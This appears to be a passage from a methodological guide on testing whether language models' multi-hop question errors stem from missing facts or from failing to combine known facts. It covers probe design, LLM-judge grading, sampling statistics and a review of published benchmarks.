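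If a model is allowed to decline, it can appear to lack facts that it knows. Yu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on 122 multi-hop questions after checking that it could give every fact they required. It declined 3.3% of them when the prompt asked for a few sentences of reasoning, 25.4% when the prompt asked for the answer alone, and 45.9% when they also dropped the formatting instructions. The rates may differ for single-fact questions, but how often a model declines evidently depends on the prompt as well as on what it knows.

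A model that isn't allowed to answer "I don't know" guesses when it lacks a fact. Asking the same question several times exposes some of these guesses, because they tend to vary more than remembered facts do. A tester looking for gaps therefore does best to forbid "I don't know" at first. The tester can then run the probe again with "I don't know" allowed, to see whether the model gives that answer when it lacks the fact.

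### Which name goes into the second probe

The procedure puts the correct name into the second probe, even if the model gave a wrong one, because a wrong name would make the probe test a different fact.

Madhwal and colleagues describe a case in which they asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for the birth date of the artist who painted the cover of *The Savage Frontier*. Working step by step, it named Keith Parkinson and gave his birth date as 22 October 1958. The correct artist is Larry Elmore, born on 5 August 1948. A tester who graded both steps against the answer key would record two gaps, although nobody had asked the model when Elmore was born. The model gave Elmore's birth date when it answered the whole question directly, so it could probably have given the date if asked for it separately.

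Using the model's own answer can also hide a gap. Suppose the first hop asked who wrote *The Master and Margarita*, and the second asked which language that writer used. A model that answered "Pasternak" to the first would answer "Russian" to the second, and the tester would credit it with a fact about Bulgakov, the actual author, when its answer was about Pasternak.

The name the model gave is still useful for explaining a wrong answer, so a tester can run both versions. If a model names Pasternak as the author, says he was born in 1890, and also answers the whole question with 1890, the wrong author probably caused the error.

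### From repeated answers to a score

Scoring a probe takes the least compute when the model is asked only once, with *greedy decoding*. The model then picks the most likely next piece of text at every step, so it gives nearly the same answer each time. Yu and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, and Madhwal and colleagues used it for every model except OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which doesn't offer the setting. However, a greedy answer looks the same whether the model gave it a much higher probability than another answer or only a slightly higher one.

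Calderon and colleagues instead ask each question eight times at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of text, and at 1 the model picks each continuation as often as its own probabilities indicate. The grade of a question $q$ is

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q},$$

where $c_q$ is the number of correct answers and $i_q$ the number of incorrect ones. The model passes if the grade is above a threshold $\tau$, which they set at 0.5. With eight gradable answers, it therefore needs at least five right, since four would be a tie. If $Q_f$ is the set of questions about a fact $f$, the model knows the fact when

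$$g(q) > \tau \quad \text{for every } q \in Q_f.$$

Their set has four questions, two in each direction. For a chain, the tester would replace the two reverse questions with more wordings of the question in the direction the chain uses.

The formula leaves out partial answers and answers that are neither correct nor incorrect, such as "I don't know". In an example from Calderon and colleagues, three correct answers, one incorrect, two partial and two that are neither give a grade of 3/4, which is a pass. A model that answered "I don't know" seven times and correctly once would get a perfect grade.

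This has little effect on their averages, because such answers are rare in their data. But a model that usually declines would often fail to supply the fact when it is needed in the middle of a chain, so a tester looking for gaps should divide by all eight answers. The grade in the example would then be 3/8, which is a fail.

### How often chance decides the result

Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers correctly each time. The chance that it gets at least five of eight right is

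$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=5}^{8} \binom{8}{k} p^k (1-p)^{8-k}.$$

If the model has to pass four wordings, and the results for each are independent, its chance of passing all four is its chance of passing each one, raised to the fourth power.

| Right on each try | Passes one wording | Passes all four |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 17% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 36% | 2% |
| 60% | 59% | 12% |
| 70% | 81% | 42% |
| 80% | 94% | 79% |
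| 90% | 99.5% | 98% |

The rule is reliable when a model is almost always right or almost always wrong, but not when its accuracy is in between. A model that is right 60% of the time passes one wording about 59% of the time, so repeating the whole test could easily reverse the result. If it has to pass all four wordings, it fails 88% of the time, even though it usually gives the right answer. Requiring all four does protect against luck, since a model that is right only 40% of the time passes a single wording in about one test in six but almost never passes all four.

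The 50% row also shows the risk of using multiple-choice questions. A model that can eliminate two of four options and guesses between the other two passes 36% of the time without knowing the answer.

Calderon and colleagues chose eight answers because the share of facts that pass is then stable to within about half a percentage point. That share is an average over 2,150 facts, so lucky and unlucky results largely cancel out, which can't happen with a single fact.

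Borderline facts are common even in strong models. When Calderon and colleagues required every gradable answer to be right instead of just a majority, the share of facts that GPT-5 could recall without thinking fell from 61.6% to 47.2%. So for about one fact in seven, GPT-5 got most of its answers to each question right but at least one answer wrong.

False gaps also accumulate over a chain. If the test for each fact wrongly reports a gap with probability $\varepsilon$, and the model knows all $k$ facts, the chance of at least one false gap is

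$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^k.$$

If the error rate is 5% per fact and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a four-hop question is 18.5%. If the 5% instead applies to each wording, and the model has to pass four wordings of each fact, there are sixteen chances to fail and the figure is 56%.

These calculations assume that the results are independent. That is plausible for the eight answers to one question, since each comes from a separate run of the same prompt, but doubtful for different wordings. A model that strongly associates the novel with Pasternak will fail every wording, and one that strongly associates it with Bulgakov will pass them all. If the results for the four wordings always matched, the model in the 60% row would pass all four 59% of the time instead of 12%, and the true rate is probably between those two figures.

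Errors on different hops may also be linked, for example if a grader mishandles dates and two of the hops ask for dates. False gaps would then affect fewer questions than if the errors were independent, but the affected questions would tend to have several.

A fact in the middle of the range is worth retesting before it is called a gap. If the tester doubles the number of answers to sixteen per wording and requires at least nine to be right, a model that is right 60% of the time has a higher chance of passing, at 72% for one wording and 26% for all four. A model that is usually right will therefore still often fail if it has to pass every wording.

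### Whether wording matters

The evidence on whether a question's wording matters looks contradictory. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that kept close to the source text with more conversational versions. They ran 104 statistical tests, covering 13 models with thinking on and off and four pairs of question types, and found no significant differences after correcting for the number of tests.

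Yu and colleagues found that wording made a considerable difference. When they also tested paraphrases, they removed 15–44% of the multi-hop questions for which a model had answered every sub-question correctly.

Both results can be true, because comparing averages can miss changes in individual facts. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 facts right with each of two wordings, but only 70 right with both. The averages are the same, even though the model gets ten facts right with the first wording and wrong with the second. A study of overall scores can safely ignore these changes, but they matter to someone checking whether the model knows a particular fact.

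The 15–44% is also a share of whole questions, and a single inconsistent fact removes the entire question. If each fact that passes once has an independent 5% chance of failing on a paraphrase, a four-fact question is removed 18.5% of the time and an eight-fact question 34% of the time. The share of inconsistent facts may therefore be much lower than the share of questions removed.

Decoding probably contributes as well. Yu and colleagues took one greedy answer per wording. If a model gives two years almost equal probability, a slight change in wording can flip its greedy answer from always right to always wrong, while barely changing the share of correct answers over repeated tries. Model size may also contribute, since most of their models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. But size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Calderon and colleagues' tests included Google's Gemma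 3 models with as few as 1 billion parameters.

The tester should use several wordings, but need not treat failure on one as proof of a gap. If a model reliably answers three wordings correctly but fails the fourth every time, the fourth may be ambiguous. If it is right about half the time on all of them, the tester should report the fact as unstable.

### Grading the answers

The tester needs a way to decide whether an answer such as "M. A. Bulgakov" matches the reference answer "Mikhail Bulgakov". The simplest method is to check for identical text, but *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites evidence that this marks many correct answers wrong. Most recent studies therefore have a language model, called an LLM judge, compare each answer with a reference. The same paper cites evidence that judges tend to accept wrong answers when they have no reference, so the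 tester should supply one.

A single reference answer may not be enough, because many people and places have several names. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) gives its judge a list of other acceptable answers and tells it to accept equivalent spellings and date formats, but to reject a reply that offers several possible answers without choosing one. This last rule is useful for probes because a reply such as "Bulgakov or Pasternak" might otherwise pass.

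Dates need particular care. Yu and colleagues accept a year that is off by one, to allow for ambiguities between calendars. Under that rule, 1890 would count as correct for Bulgakov's year of birth. But Pasternak was born in 1890, so the rule would hide the confusion that the probe is meant to find. Madhwal and colleagues allow an error of 5% in most numbers but require exact years. Without that exception, any year from 1797 to 1985 would pass as Bulgakov's year of birth.

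Partial answers are harder to score by rule. When the reference is "documentary photographer", Calderon and colleagues put the answer "photographer" in a separate category and exclude it from the grade. In a chain of questions, the better test is whether the answer is precise enough for the next question. "Bulgakov" is enough to look up the novelist's birth year, but "a Russian novelist" is not.

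Graders can disagree about an answer even when the instructions are detailed. Calderon and colleagues tell their judge that a number must be correct to the last significant figure of the reference. Yet they count "approximately 160 million" as correct when the reference is 159.2 million, which seems to conflict with that rule. A second judge, based on GPT-5, marked that answer wrong.

The two judges nevertheless agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 answers, and only about 0.1% of the answers were correct according to one and incorrect according to the other. This is reassuring about the choice of judge, but two models can share a mistake. Comparisons with people give lower figures:

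- *ListQA* (2026), a test in which models answer with lists, reports 92.8% agreement between its judge and human graders on 3,313 list items.
- *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports that its judge was about 92% accurate on short answers and 94% on long ones, in a check of 500 facts.
- *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which deals with questions about statutes, reports 88.3% agreement.
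- Yu and colleagues found 70.7% agreement between their judge and one human grader on 225 answers. They had deliberately included many difficult cases, so this understates how well the judge does on ordinary ones.

For locating gaps, the direction of a judge's errors matters more than their number, and most of these judges were too strict. In *Beyond Case Law*, the judge rejected 15% of the answers people considered correct, often because they were true but not specific enough. Yu and colleagues' judge accepted only 57% of the answers their human grader accepted, so some of the inconsistency they found across paraphrases may come from the judge rather than the models.

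Asking eight times protects against some judging errors. If a model always answers correctly and the judge rejects a random 10% of its answers, the model still passes 99.5% of the time, as in the last row of the table. But if the list of acceptable answers omits a correct name, the judge may well reject all eight answers, and the model will appear not to know the fact.

The best way to catch bad questions is to read the ones that models fail. Calderon and colleagues checked by hand the 237 facts that had at least one question that four of the strongest models all failed, both with and without thinking. They discarded 43 of these facts, or 18%, because the questions were poor. When every strong model fails a question, they may all lack the fact, but the question is worth checking before the failure is counted as a knowledge gap.

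## Working out which fact is missing

Grading the probes shows the tester which atomic facts the model failed. A failed fact may explain why the model answered the whole question wrongly, but the error could have another cause. The tester can check by giving the model the fact and asking the question again.

### The comparison step by step

As before, let $q$ be the whole question, $a^*$ its correct answer and $E$ the set of atomic facts needed to answer it. $LM(q, S)$ is the model's answer when the prompt also contains the facts in $S$.

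1. Ask $q$ closed-book and check whether the answer is $a^*$.
2. Probe every fact in $E$. Let $F$ be the set of facts that the model fails.
3. If the whole answer is wrong but $F$ is empty, record a composition failure or a misreading, and stop.
4. If the whole answer is wrong and $F$ is not empty, add the failed facts to the prompt one at a time. A fact $f$ is a located gap if $LM(q, \{f\}) = a^*$.
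5. Add all the failed facts together. If $LM(q, F) = a^*$ but no single fact was enough, the model lacked more than one.
6. If the answer is still wrong, add the facts that the model passed as well. If that works, the model can recall those facts when asked for them alone, but not while it answers the whole question. If even that fails, the model has trouble combining or reading, or the decomposition left out a fact.

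With four failed facts, steps 4 and 5 take five runs, while trying every combination would take fifteen. If the model answers correctly when given all four facts but not when given any one alone, the tester can remove them one at a time to see which ones it needed.

Each run should consist of several tries, for the same reason as with the probes. Suppose a model gets the whole question right on 40% of tries. If passing requires at least five right answers out of eight, the model will pass by luck about 17% of the time. If the tester then adds three facts in turn and none of them makes any difference, there is a 44% chance that at least one will seem to repair the answer. Comparing the share of right answers before and after each addition is safer than looking only for a change from fail to pass.

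### Why a failed probe is not enough

Models often answer the whole question correctly without a fact they were supposed to need. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...*, gave three reading systems 1,000 two-hop questions from HotpotQA, along with the two sub-questions that make up each one. One system, DecompRC, still got the whole question right about 90% of the time when it missed only the first sub-question, and 43% of the time when it missed only the second.

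One example is the question of what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective. The film is *End of Days*. A system that answered *True Lies* still gave the right year, 1999, perhaps because it found the band's name near that year in the text. Such matches are easy for these systems because they were given the relevant paragraphs, but Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern in UnifiedQA, which had no text to search.

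A model can also fail a probe for a fact that didn't cause its wrong answer. Suppose a model answers the Bulgakov question with 1966, the year the novel began to appear, and also fails the probe on Bulgakov's birth year. The model does lack the birth year, but if it still answers 1966 after the tester adds that year to the prompt, the error comes from misreading the question.

The check can mislead in the other direction too, because supplying a fact can help a model that already knows it. In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen2.5-7B with a version they had trained further on mathematical reasoning. They extracted standalone facts from the trained version's reasoning on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The original model answered 82.5% of questions about these facts correctly,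 and the trained version 81.5%, so the training had not added this knowledge.

Even so, the original model scored 63.7% on the exam with those facts in its prompt, compared with 59.0% with facts from its own reasoning. Some of the gain may come from facts the model didn't know, but supplying a fact also shows it what is relevant. Li and colleagues also caution that a supplied fact may help only because the model had trouble retrieving it.

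A simple control is to add only the facts that the model passed. If the model then answers correctly, it must have either supplied the failed fact itself or reached the answer without it, so the tester should not call that fact a located gap.

### The eight possible results

For a two-hop question, the model answers two probes and the whole question. Each answer can be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. The table lists them with their interpretations for the Bulgakov question.

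| Author probe | Birth-year probe | Whole answer | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | right | The model knows both facts and probably combined them |
| pass | pass | wrong | Composition failure, or a misread question |
| pass | fail | right | Faulty birth-year probe, or a lucky guess |
| pass | fail | wrong | Candidate gap: the birth year |
| fail | pass | right | Shortcut, or a wrong author born in the same year |
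| fail | pass | wrong | Candidate gap: the author |
| fail | fail | right | Lucky guess, shortcut or faulty probes |
| fail | fail | wrong | Candidate gaps: both facts |

The third row should be rare in a chain, because the last probe and the whole question have the same answer. A model in this row might give 1891 when asked when the author of *The Master and Margarita* was born, but not when asked about Bulgakov by name, which is the easier question. The tester should check the probe for a fault before concluding anything about the model.

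The fifth row can happen by coincidence. Ilya Ehrenburg, another Soviet novelist, was also born in 1891, so a model that thinks he wrote *The Master and Margarita* will still get the whole question right.

The rows with a candidate gap need the check. Suppose the model answers 1890, names Pasternak as the author, and gives the right birth year for Bulgakov. If the tester then adds the sentence "Mikhail Bulgakov wrote *The Master and Margarita*" and the model answers 1891, the author is a located gap.

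If the model fails both probes, the tester has to be more careful. Suppose it names Pasternak as the author and gives 1892 as Bulgakov's birth year. The tester then supplies the birth years of several novelists instead of Bulgakov's alone, so that the model can't simply copy the only year in the prompt. The model might answer as follows.

| Added to the prompt | Answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1890 |
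| Bulgakov wrote the novel | 1892 |
| Birth years of Bulgakov, Pasternak, Isaac Babel and Yevgeny Zamyatin | 1890 |
| Both additions | 1891 |

Adding either fact alone isn't enough, so the model was missing both. If the tester had supplied only Bulgakov's birth year and the model had copied it, the birth year would have looked like the only missing fact.

### Published uses of the check

The closest published version is the TRACK benchmark. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) breaks each question into atomic facts, probes a model on each fact ten times, and adds the facts the model fails to the prompt. A fact counts as known if the correct answer is the most common one. This is more lenient than requiring a majority, since four correct answers are enough if no wrong answer appears more than three times.

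One part of TRACK has 500 questions, such as where the spouse of the current UK prime minister was born. Each question combines a chain of two to six facts taken from the Wikidata database in September 2025. Many of the facts are more recent than the models' training data, so a model may still name Rishi Sunak as prime minister. The table shows the share of whole questions that each model answered correctly.

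| Model | Closed-book | With its failed facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 23.1% | 23.3% |
| Llama-3.2 11B | 32.6% | 34.0% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 17.1% | 90.9% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 26.2% | 94.1% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 26.8% | 91.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.8% | 93.7% |

For Qwen and GPT-4.1-mini, missing facts seem to explain most of the errors. Some of the gain from adding the facts could be copying, because the last fact in each chain contains the final answer. But copying can't explain all of it, because the share of questions on which Qwen-3 1.7B gave the right answer and also stated every needed fact in its reasoning rose from 4.5% to 83.6%. When a model fails on several facts, these results can't show which of them mattered, since Feng and colleagues add them all at once.

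The Llama models barely improved, and Feng and colleagues attribute this largely to the models' failure to use the facts in the prompt. If so, a model can lack a fact, receive it, and still give the wrong answer. When adding a fact doesn't change the answer, the tester should repeat the probe with the fact in the prompt. If the model still fails the probe, the test has not shown whether lacking the fact caused the wrong answer.

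TRACK also shows a drawback of adding extra facts to prevent copying. When the prompt combined the failed facts from ten questions, the share for Qwen-3 1.7B fell from 83.6% to 59.3%, while the share for GPT-4.1-mini fell only from 70.8% to 69.8%. A list of other novelists' birth years is probably harmless for a strong model, but it could confuse a weak one enough to hide a real gap.

Other studies add or remove knowledge in bulk. Li and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B facts extracted from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and Qwen's score on a set of difficult science questions rose from 35.3% to 47.2%. *FinEval-KR* (2025), which tests financial reasoning, reports that accuracy fell by about 28% for both a small Qwen model and GPT-4o as key knowledge was removed from the prompt. These experiments measure how much a model depends on supplied knowledge overall, but they don't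 identify which missing fact led to a particular error.

A similar idea helps search systems. In *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, a small classifier flags the hops whose fact seems to be missing from the retrieved passages, and the system searches again only for those. This raised accuracy on MuSiQue from 51.9% to 55.6%. Searching again at every hop took twice as many extra searches and raised it to 54.6%.

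*Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) sorts errors without probing any facts. It samples several continuations from a point in a model's reasoning. If at least one reaches the right answer, it treats the error as a problem of execution, and otherwise as a problem of knowledge. This avoids breaking the question into facts, but it can't identify which fact is missing. When few answers are plausible, it can also easily mistake a knowledge gap for an execution problem, since a model that guesses years around 1890 will sometimes hit 1891.

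### Counting errors over many questions

The same comparison can show what kinds of error a model makes most. Take an invented set of 1,000 two-hop questions with these results:

| | Whole answer right | Whole answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both facts known | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| At least one fact missing | 60 | 440 | 500 |
| Total | 360 | 640 | 1,000 |

Of the 640 errors, 440 (69%) have a candidate gap and 200 (31%) are composition failures, assuming the model read the questions correctly. The 60 right answers with a missing fact are shortcuts, lucky guesses or faulty probes.

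The 440 errors are only candidates, and the check would probably confirm fewer. When this model knows both facts, it combines them correctly 60% of the time. If it does no better with facts from the prompt, supplying the missing ones would fix only 264 of the 440 errors. On the other 176 questions, the model lacks a fact and would also fail to combine the facts if it had them, but the tester can't see the second fault until they supply the missing fact.

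Real systems also make errors that have several causes. *π-CoT* (2025) describes a system that finds facts in retrieved passages and combines them with a logic program. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, counting only the first cause of each error attributes 0.4% of errors to retrieving the right passage but not extracting the fact. Counting every cause raises that figure to 36.4%.

### Which total to divide by

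The invented model's composition failure rate depends on which total the failures are divided by. Its 200 composition failures are 40% of the 500 questions for which it knows both facts, 20% of all 1,000 questions, and 31% of its 640 errors.

Published definitions differ in the same way. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) considers only questions for which the model answers both hops correctly. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (Meng, Mohammed and Monz, 2026) divides by all wrong answers. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026), a study of search systems, also reports a share of wrong answers but excludes cases where the search missed a needed fact. That share averages 58.6%.

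The definition can even vary within a paper. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, define the compositionality gap in the text as a proportion of examples, which suggests dividing by all of them, but in a figure caption they divide by the examples for which the model solves every hop. By the caption's definition, the gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, an OpenAI model that generates reasoning before it answers. One of the four tasks behind these percentages goes from a book to its author to the author's birth year, like the Bulgakov question.

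*Demystifying Deep Search* has a similar mismatch. Its "forget rate" measures how often a model can give each missing fact when probed but fails to use it in the whole question. The paper's formula divides by the number of wrong answers for which the model had all the necessary knowledge. But the figure for xAI's Grok-4, 23.65%, matches 35 out of 148, and 148 counts both the right and wrong answers for which Grok-4 had that knowledge.

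The table compares the three totals for the invented set and for DecompRC, using the more lenient of Tang and colleagues' two methods for matching answers.

| Composition failures as a share of | Invented set | DecompRC |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with both hops right | 40% | 7.8% |
| All questions | 20% | 4.0% |
| All wrong answers | 31% | 17.4% |

Dividing by the number of questions with both hops right gives the highest rate for the invented model but not for DecompRC. DecompRC combines facts well and gets few whole questions wrong, so its few composition failures make up a larger share of its errors.

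The best way to measure how well a model combines facts is to count its failures as a share of the questions for which it knows both facts. Suppose further training raises the number of such questions in the invented set from 500 to 800, but the model still fails to combine the facts in 40% of them, which gives 320 composition failures. If it also still gets 88% of the remaining 200 questions wrong, it makes another 176 errors, and composition failures rise from 31% to 65% of all errors. This share rises because the model has learned more facts, but someone looking only at the share would think the model had become worse at combining them.

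A developer deciding what to repair first may still want the share of all errors. The safest option is to publish the counts in all eight cells, or at least the four in the invented set, so that readers can calculate any rate they need.

### Both mismatches in a study across languages

Meng and colleagues count the cases where a model answers the whole question correctly but gets a part wrong, and the cases where it gets both parts right but the whole question wrong. They call the first "unfaithfulness" and measure it as a share of all whole questions answered correctly.

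They started with the 1,000 HotpotQA questions that Tang and colleagues had split into hops, along with questions from MuSiQue. Each question came with one document per hop. They discarded any question that their models could answer without having all of its documents, which left 803 two-hop, 327 three-hop and 182 four-hop questions. They used GPT-4o-mini to translate the questions and documents from English into French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese. The documents were in the prompt, so the study tests reading rather than closed-book knowledge.

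Meng and colleagues asked Google's Gemma-3-27B the two-hop HotpotQA questions and also each hop separately. In the table, "same" means the question and both documents were in one language, and "mixed" means at least one document was in a different language from the question.

| Question language | Only first hop wrong, share of right answers: same | mixed | Both hops right, share of wrong answers: same | mixed |
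|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| French | 19% | 23% | 16% | 10% |
| Russian | 12% | 15% | 3% | 5% |
| Arabic | 10% | 25% | 17% | 10% |
| Chinese | 16% | 33% | 18% | 8% |

The composition failure rate was highest, at 18% of wrong answers, when the question and documents were all in Chinese. The paper's abstract instead describes this figure as up to 18% "of cases". Mixing languages lowered the rate for every language except Russian, but this may be because the model made more errors of other kinds, not because it combined facts better. For English questions, average word overlap with the reference answers fell from 56.1% to 48.2% when both documents were in other languages.

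Mixing languages also increased the share of right answers for which the model failed only the first hop, in every language. Failures on only the second hop were much rarer, at 5% or less. Because of the filtering, the model should not have been able to answer from the second document alone. Meng and colleagues also measured how much each document contributed to the right answer by removing words and seeing how the answer's probability changed. When the model failed the first hop, the first document still accounted for at least a third of the total contribution. So the model seems to have used the link between the documents even though it couldn't name the bridge entity when asked.

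In another test, Meng and colleagues gave the model both sub-questions and its own answers to them, then asked the whole question again. On the composition failures, average word overlap with the reference answers rose from 7.2% to 39.8%. The model had already answered those sub-questions correctly, so the prompt contained no facts it had failed to give. The control with passed facts is meant to detect this kind of repair.

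## When the model knows each fact but cannot combine them

Suppose a model names Bulgakov as the author of *The Master and Margarita* and gives 1891 as his birth year, but answers 1890 when asked what year the novel's author was born. If it read the question correctly, it failed to combine the two facts.

Models that answer without thinking often know each fact but fail to combine them. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two older open models on MQuAKE, a set of questions that chain together up to four facts. Meta's Llama 3-8B answered 2,214 of the questions wrongly, but for 1,294 of those (58%) it got every fact right when asked about each one separately. For GPT-J-6B, a model from 2021, the figure was 842 of 2,469 (34%).

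GPT-J's share is lower only because it lacked more facts. When it did know every hop, it failed more often than Llama at every length:

| Hops, all answered correctly | GPT-J-6B gets the whole wrong | Llama 3-8B gets the whole wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% of 531 | 41% of 1,029 |
| 3 | 73% of 499 | 59% of 807 |
| 4 | 81% of 220 | 59% of 672 |

### The compositionality gap

The percentages in this table are compositionality gaps, the share of questions a model answers wrong among those for which it knows every hop. The drop in accuracy from single-hop to multi-hop questions is a looser measure because it also includes errors caused by missing facts. If a model has an independent 90% chance of knowing each fact, it knows both facts for 81% of two-hop questions, so its accuracy would fall by nine points even if it combined facts perfectly.

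Khandelwal and Pavlick confirmed in 2025 that newer models still have the gap. They used 18 two-step tasks, some factual and others involving translation, arithmetic or spelling. Depending on the task, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 failed on 20% to 100% of the examples for which it could do each step separately.

They then compared more models on four of the tasks. The gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 39% in the largest (405 billion), but all of that improvement came below 70 billion parameters. Thinking before answering also reduced the gap, from 41% in DeepSeek-V3 to 31% in DeepSeek-R1. That is a smaller difference than the one between GPT-4o and o4-mini.

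Their prompts may inflate the gap somewhat. Each prompt gave the model ten pairs, such as book titles matched with years, and then a new title, without stating the question. The model had to infer that the years were the authors' birth years and not, say, the years of publication.

A wrong answer sometimes shows directly that a model failed to combine facts it knows. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes three small models that knew nearly every hop of 20 simple chains but answered only 11 to 14 of the full questions correctly. When they were wrong, they typically stopped one hop early and gave the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

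### The double-gate protocol

All these studies count a hop as known after one right answer, which can be luck. Yu and colleagues set a stricter condition. A question has to pass two gates before it counts as a test of combining:

1. The model answers four paraphrased probes for each fact. The fact is stable if all the answers are right, and every fact in the question must be stable.
2. The model answers each sub-question on its own, worded as the fact appears in the whole question. All of these answers must be right too.
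3. The model answers the whole question. If the answer is wrong, the case is a *residual composition failure*.

If $G_d$ is the set of questions with $d$ facts that pass both gates, and $E_d$ is the set of those that the model then gets wrong, the failure rate is

$$R(d) = \frac{|E_d|}{|G_d|}.$$

This is the compositionality gap with a stricter test of knowledge, since a four-fact question enters the denominator only if the model gives 20 right answers. With the second gate alone, the failure rates were only 2.5 to 9.8 points higher, so unstable facts explain a small part of the gap.

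The benchmark has 390 questions, built from 79 dated historical events such as the invention of the telephone in 1876. They come in four types:

| Type | Number of facts | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | 2 | Say which of two events, more than 50 years apart, came first |
| Ranking | 4, 6 or 8 | Put a list of events in order |
| Before or after | 4, 6 or 8 | Pick the event that came after (or before) a given one |
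| Interval | 4 to 11 | Pick the event that fell between two others |

Some of these questions may have more than one right answer, although the design calls for one. The printed example of the third type asks which event happened after the signing of Magna Carta in 1215, and its options include the Black Death and the invention of the printing press, which both came later. The interval example also has two right answers. If the real questions have the same fault, a model will lose marks for some right answers.

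Yu and colleagues tested open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, almost never passed the gates, and Yu and colleagues conclude that these models lack the facts. But one of them, Llama-3-8B, scored 0.0% on dates as famous as that of the moon landing, so it more likely had trouble with the instructions.

### Three models that know the dates equally well

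The main result is that three models that had been trained further knew the dates about equally well but failed pair questions at different rates. Qwen3-8B, DeepHermes-3 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave stable answers to 87.7%, 88.0% and 89.9% of the probes. Of the pair questions that passed both gates, Qwen3 failed 0%, DeepHermes 47% and Qwen2.5 12%.

Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to training. Qwen3 was trained with reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt questions and makes its successful attempts more likely, while DeepHermes was trained to imitate written-out reasoning.

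The percentages stand for 0 of 17, 3 of 25 and 9 of 19 questions. If Qwen3 and DeepHermes were equally good, the chance of all nine failures falling to DeepHermes would be about 1 in 1,000, so that difference is probably real. The same calculation for Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 gives 1 in 5, which is weak evidence. Yu and colleagues also ran three side tests, and these give a less dramatic picture of DeepHermes:

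| Test | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepHermes-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair questions in the main benchmark | 0% | 12% | 47% |
| 360 short questions on widely known facts | 0% | 11% | 16% |
| Harder short questions | 3% | 50% | 40% |
| Mixed science and history | 21% | 27% | 24% |

Qwen3 does best in every row, though not by much in the last. DeepHermes does worse than Qwen2.5 on some tests but not on others. Models that know single facts equally well can still differ in how well they combine them, but the 47-point difference is not a reliable estimate of the effect's usual size.

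Yu and colleagues reviewed 251 failures from the first and last of these side tests and found that 70 of them (28%) were artefacts of format or scoring. The true share may be higher, because they print five of the remaining failures as examples and three of those look like faulty questions. One asks what happened after Sputnik 1 but before the moon landing, and the model's answer, Yuri Gagarin's flight, is marked wrong because the answer key lists the Cuban Missile Crisis. The model declined to answer in 27 of the failures not counted as artefacts.

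### Question type, length and thinking

The type of question matters as much as its length. Among four-fact questions, Qwen3 failed 5 of 13 before-or-after questions, 7 of 17 interval questions and 13 of 14 rankings. This is partly because rankings are harder to guess. Four events have 24 possible orders, so a random guess is right about 4% of the time, compared with 25% for a question with four options.

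Longer questions have higher failure rates, but this does not show that each step gets harder, because more facts give more chances for an error. Qwen2.5 answered 30% of the four-fact questions correctly and 19% of the eight-fact ones. If it had to get every fact right within the whole question, with the same chance for each, that chance would be 74% for four facts and 81% for eight. This calculation is rough, because eight-fact questions that pass the gates tend to use the facts the model knows best. The failure rate rises most between two facts and four, where the type of question also changes.

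Few long questions pass the gates, and only 11 of the eight-fact questions did for Qwen3. One of the paper's tables gives Qwen3's failure rate on these questions as 100%, but the text gives 92.3%, and the breakdown by type adds up to 10 of 11.

Qwen3 corrected most of the failures when it was allowed to think at length. Yu and colleagues' standard prompt allows one to four sentences of reasoning, which leaves little room to list eight dates and sort them. With longer thinking, Qwen3 corrected 13 of 18 failures on four-fact questions, 7 of 10 on six-fact questions and 3 of 4 on eight-fact questions. The paper reports this as "70–75%", a range based on 32 failures in total.

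With thinking, Qwen3 failed only 4% of rankings but 53% of before-or-after questions. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that some chain structures remain hard even with long reasoning. A simpler possibility is that many of the before-or-after questions have two right answers, like the printed one about Magna Carta. If so, more thinking would not help the model determine which answer is in the key.

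### Training a model to combine dates

To test whether training can reduce composition failures, Yu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct further reinforcement learning on whole questions. The table shows its failure rate after each version of the training.

| Questions used in training | 2 facts | 4 facts | 6 facts | 8 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 69.8% | 78.9% | 81.1% |
| 2 and 4 facts | 4.2% | 24.5% | 59.5% | 74.2% |
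| 2, 4 and 6 facts | 4.0% | 24.1% | 52.4% | 76.9% |
| 2, 4 and 6 facts, trained longer | 0.0% | 8.5% | 27.9% | 71.9% |
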